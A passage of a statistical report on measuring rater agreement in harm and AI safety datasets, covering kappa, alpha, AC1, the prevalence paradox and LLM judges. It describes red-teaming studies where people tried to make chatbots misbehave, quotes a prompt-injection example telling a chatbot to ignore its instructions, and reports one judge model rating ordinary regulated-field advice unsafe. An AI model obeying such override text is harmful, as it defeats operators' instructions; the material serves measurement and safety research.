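For labels without an order, the distance is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. Alpha then nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows. The only difference is that Dₑ for alpha excludes pairs of a rating with itself, which matters only in small datasets. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa, but the two are approximately equal only if both raters use the labels at the same rates.

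The distance function lets alpha handle ordered scales. Suppose two pairs of raters score six texts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful).

| Text | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 |

Each pair disagrees on two of the six texts, and each score appears as often in one pair's ratings as in the other's. Both pairs have an alpha of 0.56 with the match-or-mismatch distance. With the squared difference between scores, 0 against 1 counts as 1 and 0 against 4 counts as 16. The expected distance is then 6 for both pairs, because it depends only on how often they use each score. The observed distance is (1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.33 for the first pair and (16 + 4) ÷ 6 = 3.33 for the second, so the first pair's alpha rises to 0.94 and the second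 pair's falls to 0.44.

Squared differences, like means, treat the steps on the scale as equal. Krippendorff's ordinal distance avoids this by counting how many ratings in the dataset lie between two scores. In this example, it makes 0 against 4 count four times as much as 0 against 1, instead of sixteen times. Weighted kappa, Cohen's extension of kappa to ordered scales, similarly penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, with penalties that grow in proportion to either the difference or its square. A paper that reports only "alpha" or "weighted kappa" omits the choice of distance, which can change the result by half the scale.

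Agreement is also harder to measure when a text can have several labels. Menzner and Leidner describe three people who marked news sentences with any of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose two types and the second chose three others. They had no types in common, but they agreed on 26 of 31 decisions, or 84%, because neither chose the remaining 26 types. Adding irrelevant labels to the list would raise this figure. Correcting for chance helps, but a Fleiss-type coefficient calculated over all labels together weights each label by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of ratings that apply it. An insult label used in 6% of ratings gets about 28 times the weight of a threat label used in 0.2%, so the combined figure would hardly change even if raters had no agreement about threats.

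### The prevalence paradox

Here are two raters' labels for two different samples of 1,000 texts.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | 10 | 20 | 20 | 950 |
| Balanced sample | 480 | 20 | 20 | 480 |

The raters agree on 960 texts in each sample, but kappa is much lower in the skewed one, an effect called the prevalence paradox. In the skewed sample, each rater flags 3% of the texts, so Pₑ = 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942) = 0.31. In the balanced sample, each rater flags half the texts, so Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.92.

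The paradox looks less strange when we compute agreement on each label separately. Positive agreement is

2 × both flag ÷ (2 × both flag + only A flags + only B flags),

and negative agreement is the same calculation for the texts that raters pass. Positive agreement in the skewed sample is 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. If one rater has flagged a text, the chance that the other did too is only one in three. Negative agreement is 0.98.

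The table below adds Gwet's AC1, which is an alternative to kappa, and a coefficient that sets the chance baseline at 0.5. The last column shows the average value each statistic would have if both raters flagged 3% of texts at random.

| Statistic | Skewed sample | Balanced sample | Random flagging at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0 |
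| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Fixed baseline of 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Positive agreement | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Negative agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

### Whether kappa or AC1 misleads

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 the paradox that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, and they recommended reporting positive and negative agreement alongside kappa. Kilem Gwet attributed the paradox to the baseline used for chance agreement and proposed a different one. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), Gwet gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as "+" or "−". Both raters choose "+" for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.94, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet finds counterintuitive.

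In Gwet's view, kappa's baseline is too high because it treats every rating as a possible guess, whereas raters guess only when they are unsure. A rater who guesses tosses a fair coin, and so agrees with the other rater half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of flags. The estimate is 1 when raters flag half the texts, as they would if they guessed every time, and it shrinks toward 0 when they flag almost none. Chance agreement is then half of this, 2p(1 − p), and

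AC1 = (Pₒ − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

For the skewed sample, 2p(1 − p) is 0.058 and AC1 is 0.96.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two unrelated raters disagree. As harmful texts get rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, yet AC1 subtracts less for it. Raters who flag 3% of texts at random get an AC1 of 0.94, and the two raters at the start of this section, who never flagged the same text, would get 0.89. It is also hard to believe that unsure raters toss a coin when rating harm, since a rater who has just read 200 harmless comments and is unsure about the next one will probably mark it harmless.

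Gwet has a good argument about the raters themselves. Suppose two people each classify 98% of harmful texts and 98% of harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. On average, they will produce almost exactly the balanced sample above if 500 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and the skewed one if only 10 are. Kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.31 only because the proportion of harmful texts changed, while the raters' skill stayed the same. This is a serious defect if the coefficient is meant to measure that skill.

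But a dataset's users depend on the labels, and the labels in the skewed sample are worse. Each rater flags about 30 texts there, of which only about ten are harmful, so two thirds of the flags are false alarms even though the rater is right 98% of the time. *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) quotes Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. Harmful texts are harder to tell from harmless ones when nearly all texts are harmless, and on this view a low kappa accurately reflects how well the raters distinguished them.

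For harmful-content datasets, Kraemer's side has the better case, because the rare label is usually the one people want to use. AC1's supporters can also cite simulations, which Menzner and Leidner summarize, in which AC1 varies less from sample to sample than kappa does. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at a flagging rate of 3%, AC1 can only range from about 0.94, when the raters share no flags, to 1. Gwet's other claim, that AC1 is less biased, depends on a definition of "true" reliability taken from the same coin-tossing model, as Vach and Gerke object.

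AC1 can be high even when raters rarely agree on which texts should get the less common label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize Reddit posts about harms from AI, and two researchers checked whether 100 of the summaries included the main harm. They agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.92. These figures are possible only if one researcher called three summaries incomplete, the other called six incomplete, and just one summary was in both groups. In a smaller check of 14 labels, raw agreement was 0.857, kappa 0 and AC1 0.835. Kappa is always 0 when one rater gives every text the same label and the other doesn't, as happened here. Rowe and colleagues interpret all the AC1 values as strong reliability. The values support the claim that most summaries were complete, but they are not evidence that the researchers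 could recognize an incomplete one.

A low kappa doesn't show whether the raters were careless or few of the texts were harmful. The four counts in the table for two raters do show this. Menzner and Leidner also advise dataset builders to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, since it's easy to find one that makes the data look good.

### The malicious-code corpora

Young and Moody's eight corpora are an unusually clean demonstration because the same five models answered the same question about all of them. In four, nearly every prompt asked for code. The table omits the eighth corpus, which has only ten prompts.

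| Corpus | Prompts | Share labeled code by majority | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 320 | 100% | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 100% | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 99.9% | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 100% | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| Harmful behaviors | 520 | 24% | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 71% | 0.901 | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 39% | 0.839 | 0.664 |

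RMCBench has slightly higher raw agreement than the harmful-behaviors corpus, but its kappa is around zero, compared with 0.91 for the latter. Young and Moody conclude that kappa is uninformative for the four one-sided corpora and use raw agreement to measure their reliability.

This is reasonable for MalwareBench, where the figures imply about nine dissenting votes out of 1,600. It is less convincing for RedCode, where 60 of 160 prompts each drew one dissenting vote calling the prompt a request for information. If the models had cast those 60 votes at random, about eight prompts would have drawn two or more of them, but none did. One possible explanation is that a single model read the instructions differently and cast most of the dissenting votes, since one model cannot vote twice on the same prompt. Young and Moody publish each model's votes, so a user can check this. CySecBench has about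 the same raw agreement as RedCode, but the models mostly picked out the same prompts, and kappa is 0.66.

The "code" labels in these corpora can be correct even though kappa is near zero. RMCBench consists of code requests by design, and a corpus with no requests for information can't be used to test whether the models recognize them. The evidence that the models can recognize such requests comes from the three mixed corpora.

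Kappa is undefined when every rating is the same, because Pₒ and Pₑ are then both 1 and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), which describes an earlier release of the same labels by a different panel of models, reports a kappa of 1.000 for MalwareBench, where all five models labelled every prompt as code. For RMCBench, where there can have been only a few dissenting votes, it reports −0.001, so a few votes can move kappa from the highest possible grade to the lowest. The 95% interval for RMCBench runs from −0.003 to 1.000. It was calculated by bootstrapping, which recomputes kappa on many random resamples of the prompts. Some resamples presumably included none of the few disputed prompts, and the software must have counted those as perfect agreement.

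### Disagreement about a single text

An agreement coefficient describes a whole dataset, so finding the texts that divide raters requires a measure for each text. Two common measures are variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of raters who chose score k. Entropy is 0 when all raters choose the same score and grows as they spread over more scores.

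The third, distance from unimodality, measures how far the ratings depart from a single peak. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) calculates it by starting at the most common score and moving outward in both directions. If there is only one peak, the share of raters choosing each score falls or stays level with every step. Otherwise, the measure is the largest rise from one score to the next. The maximum is 0.5, when half the raters choose one score and half choose another that isn't next to it. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) uses a normalized version, which divides the result by the share of raters who chose the most common score so that it runs from 0 to 1.

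Here are the three measures for some sets of five ratings on the scale from 0 to 4. The first two sets are the ratings of the two comments from earlier in the report that both have a mean of 1.8.

| Ratings | Mean | Variance | Largest possible variance | Entropy (bits) | Normalized distance from a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 3.96 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 1.8 | 2.16 | 3.96 | 1.92 | 0.50 |
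| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1.6 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Entropy ignores the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish four raters at 2 and one at 1 from four raters at 0 and one at 4. It ranks the second comment as most disputed because its ratings cover four different scores. Variance and distance from a single peak both rank the last comment, whose raters form two opposed groups, as most disputed. With so few raters, though, a peak may be one person. In the third row, a single rater at 4, who may have clicked the wrong button, produces a disagreement score of 0.25.

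The column of largest possible variances follows from the limits of the scale. On a scale from 0 to M, every rating x satisfies x² ≤ Mx. The average of the squared ratings is therefore at most M times their mean m. Since the variance equals the average of the squares minus m²,

variance ≤ Mm − m² = m(M − m).

On a scale from 0 to 4, the variance of a text's ratings can be as high as 4 if their mean is 2, but no higher than 0.39 if their mean is 0.1, because the mean can only be near either end of the scale if almost everyone gave nearly the same score. These limits apply when the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin divide by one less than that number, as statisticians usually do when estimating a variance from a sample, which makes every figure for five ratings 25% larger.

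On a bounded severity scale, the maximum possible variance of a text's scores forms an arch when plotted against their mean. The points on such a plot will tend to be low at both ends and higher in the middle, whatever the texts contain. A finding that raters disagree most about moderately harmful texts is therefore partly a result of arithmetic. For yes/no labels it is entirely so, because the variance is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who flag the text. In a skewed dataset, where most texts have a mean close to 0, the average variance will also be low even if the raters place their few high scores at random.

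Dividing each variance by its limit removes the arch, but it makes a lone dissenter count as much as a group split three to two. Both cases, shown in the third and fourth rows of the table, reach 100% of their limits. It's safer to compare texts with similar means.

### The reliability of an averaged score

Kappa and alpha describe how well individual raters agree. Most builders publish an average or a majority label, which is steadier than any one rating. For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts. If the variance between texts is T and the variance among ratings of the same text is E, the reliability of one rating is

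r = T ÷ (T + E).

Averaging k independent ratings leaves T as it is and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is T ÷ (T + E/k), which can be rewritten as

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose r is 0.30, so that T is 30 and E is 70. With five raters, E shrinks to 14 and the reliability is 30 ÷ 44 = 0.68. With ten, E shrinks to 7 and the reliability is 30 ÷ 37 = 0.81. Three raters, a common number for harm datasets, give a reliability of only 0.56, and reaching 0.90 takes 21 raters.

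The same set of ratings can thus yield a reliability of 0.30 or 0.81, so a paper has to specify which one it reports. James lists six versions of the intraclass correlation in pairs, one for a single rating and one for an average. Some versions ignore constant differences between raters. If one rater scores four texts 0, 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two are perfectly consistent but never give the same score. The difference doesn't matter if a user only wants to rank the texts, but it does if the user will remove everything rated 3 or more.

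The formula holds only if raters make independent errors. If all ten raters misread a reclaimed slur in the same way, their shared mistake is counted as a real difference between texts, which raises the reliability. This is a particular risk with panels of language models, because models trained on similar data can easily share a misreading. Like kappa, reliability also depends on the mix of texts. If the builder sampled milder texts and T fell from 30 to 10, the same raters would have a reliability of 0.125 for one rating and 0.42 for the average of five.

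Taking the majority label of several raters also raises agreement. In the earlier release of the malicious-code labels, the five models had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876. Young and Moody compared that panel's majority labels with those of their new panel for 3,031 prompts and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.952. They say the two panels have no model in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both lists, so the comparison is slightly less independent than they claim.

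### Where the verbal grades come from

Papers often translate a kappa into a word. The words nearly always come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch.

| Kappa | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Other statisticians chose different divisions. On a scale that Cicchetti and Sara Sparrow published in 1981, a kappa of 0.50 is "fair" and one of 0.75 is "excellent", while Landis and Koch's scale rates them "moderate" and "substantial".

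The cutoffs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Krippendorff relied on variables above 0.80 and drew only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Computational linguists adopted this rule in the 1990s, although it was a research group's working practice and nobody had derived it from how unreliable labels affect results. Krippendorff later wrote that the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A dataset used to ban accounts would therefore need a higher standard than one used to estimate a trend.

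Researchers now also apply the Landis and Koch grades to AC1. Vach and Gerke reject this practice because AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa. In the skewed sample of 1,000 texts, agreement would be "fair" by kappa (0.31) and "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.96). The kappa grade is also uncertain because only ten texts were flagged by both raters. A 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.15 ("slight") to 0.47 ("moderate").

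The grades also can't be compared between datasets with different shares of harmful texts. Two raters who each label 95% of texts correctly have a kappa of 0.81 when half the texts are harmful, which is graded "almost perfect". The raters in the earlier example are more accurate, at 98%, but their kappa is graded only "fair" when 1% of the texts are harmful.

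## Agreement reported for harm datasets

Published agreement coefficients for harm datasets range from below zero to above 0.9. Part of this variation reflects how hard the judgment is. Much of the rest comes from which texts the dataset builders chose, how they trained their raters and which formula they used.

### Anthropic's red-team dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early dataset of attacks on chatbots. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant misbehave. Participants chose their own topics, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn, the attackers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

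The dataset contains 38,961 attacks on twelve models: a plain language model and three kinds with safety measures, each in three sizes. Nearly half the attacks targeted a single model, because the researchers needed those conversations as training data. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template, such as asking for a term that starts with a given letter and is insulting to a group.

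After each conversation, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The ratings peak at 0 and 4, with more at 0, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time. Because the attackers knew what they had been trying to get, Ganguli and colleagues checked whether other people would agree with their ratings. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two large models, and three reviewers read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the same scale.

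Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers together was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers merged the scores into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Reviewers may have agreed better with each other than with the attacker because they saw only the transcript, while the attacker had planned the attack. Some transcripts also called for expertise that the reviewers may not have had. For example, reviewers could agree that a bomb recipe looks dangerous without knowing whether it would work.

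The reviewers also gave each transcript up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. "Other" was also common, so the list missed much of what attackers tried. The researchers measured agreement on success but not on the tags, so it is unclear whether the reviewers found topics easier to judge.

### Why merging scores raised the kappa

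Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so a 3 against a 4 counts as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 against a 4. When ratings have two peaks, many disagreements are between adjacent scores. For example, two raters may both think an attack failed, but one gives it a 0 and the other a 1. Merging adjacent scores into one category removes these disagreements.

Two hypothetical sets of attacks show how much the peaks matter. In both, raters can narrow each attack to two neighboring scores but choose between them at random.

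| Scores the attacks receive | Kappa with five scores | Kappa with a cutoff at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks: half get 0 or 1, half get 3 or 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| One peak: a third get 1 or 2, a third get 2 or 3, a third get 3 or 4 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

When the scores have two peaks, the cutoff falls in the empty middle of the scale, so raters who disagree about an attack's score still put it on the same side of the cutoff. A single peak places the cutoff among attacks scored 2 or 3, and raters disagree about which side those belong on.

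The actual rise, from 0.32 to 0.49, was much smaller than in either example, so many of the disagreements must have been about whether the attack worked at all. If the raters called 35% of the attacks successful, as the attackers did, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters would disagree on about 23% of them. The way texts are selected can also keep agreement low. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts chosen because a safety classifier had misjudged them, even after merging a four-point harm scale into yes and no.

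### Kinds of harm and degrees of harm

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, provide good evidence that raters agree better on what a text is about than on how bad it is. They wrote 175 prompts about disability for testing chatbots, and four raters labelled each one. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability and 0.63 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. It was only 0.43 to 0.56 for three ratings of severity: how urgently someone should respond, how serious the legal consequences are, and how much a person would be hurt.

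The dataset's builders wrote each prompt for one disability area, and many prompts name the disability, as in a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. A high alpha for disability type is therefore almost guaranteed. Rating severity, however, requires annotators to guess what will happen to someone who reads the answer.

The raters' median harm scores ranged from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A rank correlation ignores whether one rater scores everything higher than another, while alpha counts that as disagreement. Each category also contains at least ten prompts, so a rater's odd scores for single prompts partly cancel out in the average. The correlation is good evidence of agreement on categories, but it doesn't show that raters would put individual prompts in the same order. Kim and colleagues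 also say that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with four nearly identical rankings.

*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) covers 397 Punjabi songs, cut into segments of about 30 seconds. Four native speakers each rated the same 158 segments, and the other 2,238 had one rater each.

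| Label | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Profanity | 0.84 |
| Drug references | 0.75 |
| Misogyny | 0.67 |
| Toxic or not | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.64 |
| Explicit or implicit | 0.61 |
| Other toxic content | 0.57 |
| Severity | 0.57 |
| Gang references | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | 0.25 |
| Casteism | 0.00 |

Profanity had the highest kappa, as expected for a label that depends on particular words. Casteism had a kappa of zero because hardly any of the shared segments contained it, an example of the prevalence paradox. Kappa was undefined for harmful religious content because every rating was the same.

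The figure for severity overstates how well raters agreed on the severity of toxic segments. Raters marked the severity of every non-toxic segment as "not applicable", and the calculation treats this as a fourth level. Two raters who both label a segment non-toxic therefore automatically agree on its severity. If the shared segments had the same mix of labels as the whole corpus, raters who agreed this well on toxicity but chose the severity of toxic segments at random would still have a severity kappa of about 0.40.

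*The Body as Status* (2026), a study of fitness videos on TikTok, shows an even wider gap between agreement on category and agreement on severity. Kappas for a video's main category ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, while the intraclass correlation for severity of harm, rated from 1 to 5, was 0.41. However, the raters had discussed and reconciled disputed categories before the researchers calculated the kappas, so the comparison overstates the gap. The two raters' severity scores were within one point of each other for 69% of the videos, but two people choosing among the five scores at random would be that close 52% of the time.

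The way a question is asked can also make a category look easy to label. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two raters saw a harmful prompt with a proposed category and confirmed or rejected that category. Their kappa was 0.84. Choosing from a list of categories is harder, and seeing the same suggestion may also push both raters toward the same answer.

The pattern has exceptions. Gang references are a fairly concrete label, yet the Punjabi raters agreed on them less than on severity. In DisaBench, two raters labeled each of 525 chatbot responses harmful or safe, and the average kappa was only 0.31. Both raters found 67 responses harmful, and they split on another 143, so when one rater called a response harmful, the other agreed slightly less than half the time. Kappa was 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for those that might ignore a disability,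 though both figures are very uncertain because each rests on about 30 responses. Still, raters can clearly disagree on a yes/no question when they have to decide whether sympathy is condescending.

Raters agree on swear words, drugs and named disabilities because these are visible in the text. They agree less on a text's effects or its author's attitude, whether they give a numeric rating or a yes-or-no answer.

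### The line between hateful and offensive

HateXplain is a widely used dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each rated by three people as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the raters were not unanimous on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, while the other 545 (57.4%) had at least one rater who chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement is concentrated at the line between "hate speech" and "offensive", but raters disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful at all. Merging "hate speech" and "offensive" into one harmful category would reduce the disputed share of the test set from about half to a little under 30%.

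| Majority label | Disputed posts in the test set |
|---|---|
| Offensive | 67.9% |
| Hate speech | 50.5% |
| Normal | 35.5% |

"Offensive" is the middle category, which helps explain why it has the highest rate of disagreement. A rater who disagrees with that label can choose "hate speech" or "normal", while each of the outer categories has only one adjacent category.

HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words that led them to their choice, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of raters who had chosen different labels for the 405 posts. For 58% of these pairs, the shared words made up at least half of all the words that either rater had highlighted, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who chose the same label overlapped no more than this. If carelessness were the main cause of disagreement, we would expect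 raters who disagreed to have noticed different things. The test is fairly weak, though, since a slur in a short post gives even an inattentive rater an obvious word to highlight. The overlap fits best with raters who see the same insult but differ on how severe it must be to count as hate.

A much larger study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter. They agreed only moderately on the boundary between hate and other speech, and agreed most on the more extreme forms of hate.

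### A severity scale with high agreement

One study seems to contradict the idea that judgments of degree are unreliable. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, sent 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models. Seventeen trained raters scored the 2,904 responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), with a short description of each level. They produced 47,408 ratings, about 16 per response, with an alpha of about 0.80.

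Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, later reported agreement for each model separately. AC2 in the table is the version of AC1 for ordered scales.

| Model that wrote the responses | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |

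Alpha ranges from 0.28 to 0.94 across the four models, even though the raters, prompts and scale were the same for all of them. Raters gave identical scores to Claude's responses more often than to Pixtral's, and Claude's AC2 is far higher than Pixtral's, but its alpha is far lower. Nearly all of Claude's responses were harmless, and this skew lowers alpha even when raters mostly agree (the prevalence paradox). Skew can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also gave few harmful responses and has the highest alpha.

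Van Doren and Ford attribute the low figure for Claude to its frequent refusals. Raters flagged refusals separately, and the later study's charts of disagreement place them at 0, below "not at all harmful". If the coefficients also treated a refusal as its own level, two raters who agreed that a reply was harmless could still count as disagreeing because only one had flagged it as a refusal. That would explain why exact agreement was only 64% for a model whose responses were rarely harmful. Ford and colleagues instead take the low alphas as a sign that the responses were ambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with an AC2 of 0.96.

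The overall alpha of 0.80 is also higher because it pools the four models. The first study counted about 11% of Claude's responses as harmful, against 62% of Pixtral's. Telling such different responses apart raises alpha and is easier than ranking the responses of one model. Alpha is also higher than exact agreement for three of the models, so the formula must have given partial credit for near misses, unlike the one used for Anthropic's 0.32.

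### Language models as raters

Developers of AI systems increasingly use language models to rate responses, and the models' ratings also differ. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models answer six yes/no questions about the same chatbot responses. One set of 300 responses dealt with advice and automated decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and another of 56 with violence, self-harm and crime. The table gives the results for English.

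| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it contain warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

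Refusals to discuss violence are easy to recognize, and the models' labels for them had an alpha of 0.90. Their agreement on the cultural sensitivity of the same responses was no better than chance. Agreement on the Punjabi songs differed in a similar way between profanity and sentiment. The advice responses contained almost no refusals, so the alpha of 0.40 for refusal in that set depends on a handful of cases.

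Agreement on the safety of advice was worse, slightly below what chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other models mostly labeled it safe. If five of six models always agree and the sixth always differs, ten of the fifteen pairs agree, which gives a raw agreement of 67%. One model's different reading of "safe" could therefore produce most of the disagreement. Haiku's reading is defensible, and a clearer question could have specified which reading to use.

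The researchers found similar patterns in five other languages, but their French and Farsi results for the advice responses are identical in all twelve figures, probably because of a copying error.

Models built specifically to detect unsafe content also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the kappas for the three pairs among LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical weapons. Each model misses particular kinds of unsafe content, so combining their votes would not average out their errors as if they were random.

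Language models often agree with one another more than people do. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports a higher alpha among nine models than among human raters on nine of the ten items of a hate speech scale. The models may agree more because they judge better or because they share the same tendencies.

### One model and two people

Researchers often justify using a model as a rater by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of this kind. Two people and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each judged 1,050 exchanges on whether the chatbot's response complied with a malicious request.

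| Pair | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| Person 1 and Gemini | 95.4% | 0.83 |
| Person 2 and Gemini | 92.6% | 0.67 |

Gemini agreed with person 1 better than person 2 did, but person 1 and Gemini flagged similar numbers of exchanges (161 and 163), while person 2 flagged only 103. With such different rates, the two people could not have reached a kappa above 0.75 even if person 1 had flagged everything that person 2 did. Person 1 did flag 93 of person 2's 103. Most of their disagreement therefore looks like a difference in their thresholds for flagging, and Gemini's threshold happened to resemble person 1's. With only two people, nobody can tell which of them is more typical.

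Mishra and colleagues then used Gemini to label all 41,944 exchanges in their corpus. It labeled 3.7% of them harmful, compared with 15.5% in the audit, so the audit sample must contain many more harmful exchanges than a random sample would. If person 1 and Gemini labeled the rest of the corpus the way they labeled the audit sample, their kappa there would be about 0.65, not 0.83. A builder deciding how far to trust a model's labels should estimate agreement at the prevalence of harm in the texts the model will label.

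In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, agreement between people was slightly higher (kappa 0.76) than agreement between the model and people (0.71). But there were only 90 comparisons between people and 180 with the model, too few to treat the 0.05 gap as real.

### Labels on prompts and labels on exchanges

The prompts in the October 2026 audit came from four public datasets and were already labeled benign or malicious. These labels agreed poorly with judgments of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.27 for Gemini, 0.24 for person 1 and 0.17 for person 2. Across the whole corpus, the prompt labels matched Gemini's labels on 50.5% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.06.

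The low kappa between prompt and exchange labels doesn't show that either set is unreliable, because prompt labels describe what someone asked for and exchange labels describe how the chatbot responded. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but the seven chatbots answered most of these safely, and only 3.7% of exchanges were labeled harmful. With rates this far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.07, and the observed value is close to that limit. The published figures imply that roughly 97% of the harmful responses came from prompts labeled malicious, but the label was a very poor sign that a given chatbot would respond harmfully. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one chatbot to respond harmfully, only 18 did so for all seven.

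The prompt labels also mix two meanings of "malicious". In one of the source datasets, it means a harmful instruction, such as a request for help with a crime. In two others, it means a prompt injection, which is an attempt to override the system operator's instructions. A prompt that tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a poem is an injection but harms nobody. Someone who merges datasets because they all have a column called "malicious" will combine the two meanings without noticing.

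### Why the coefficients can't be ranked

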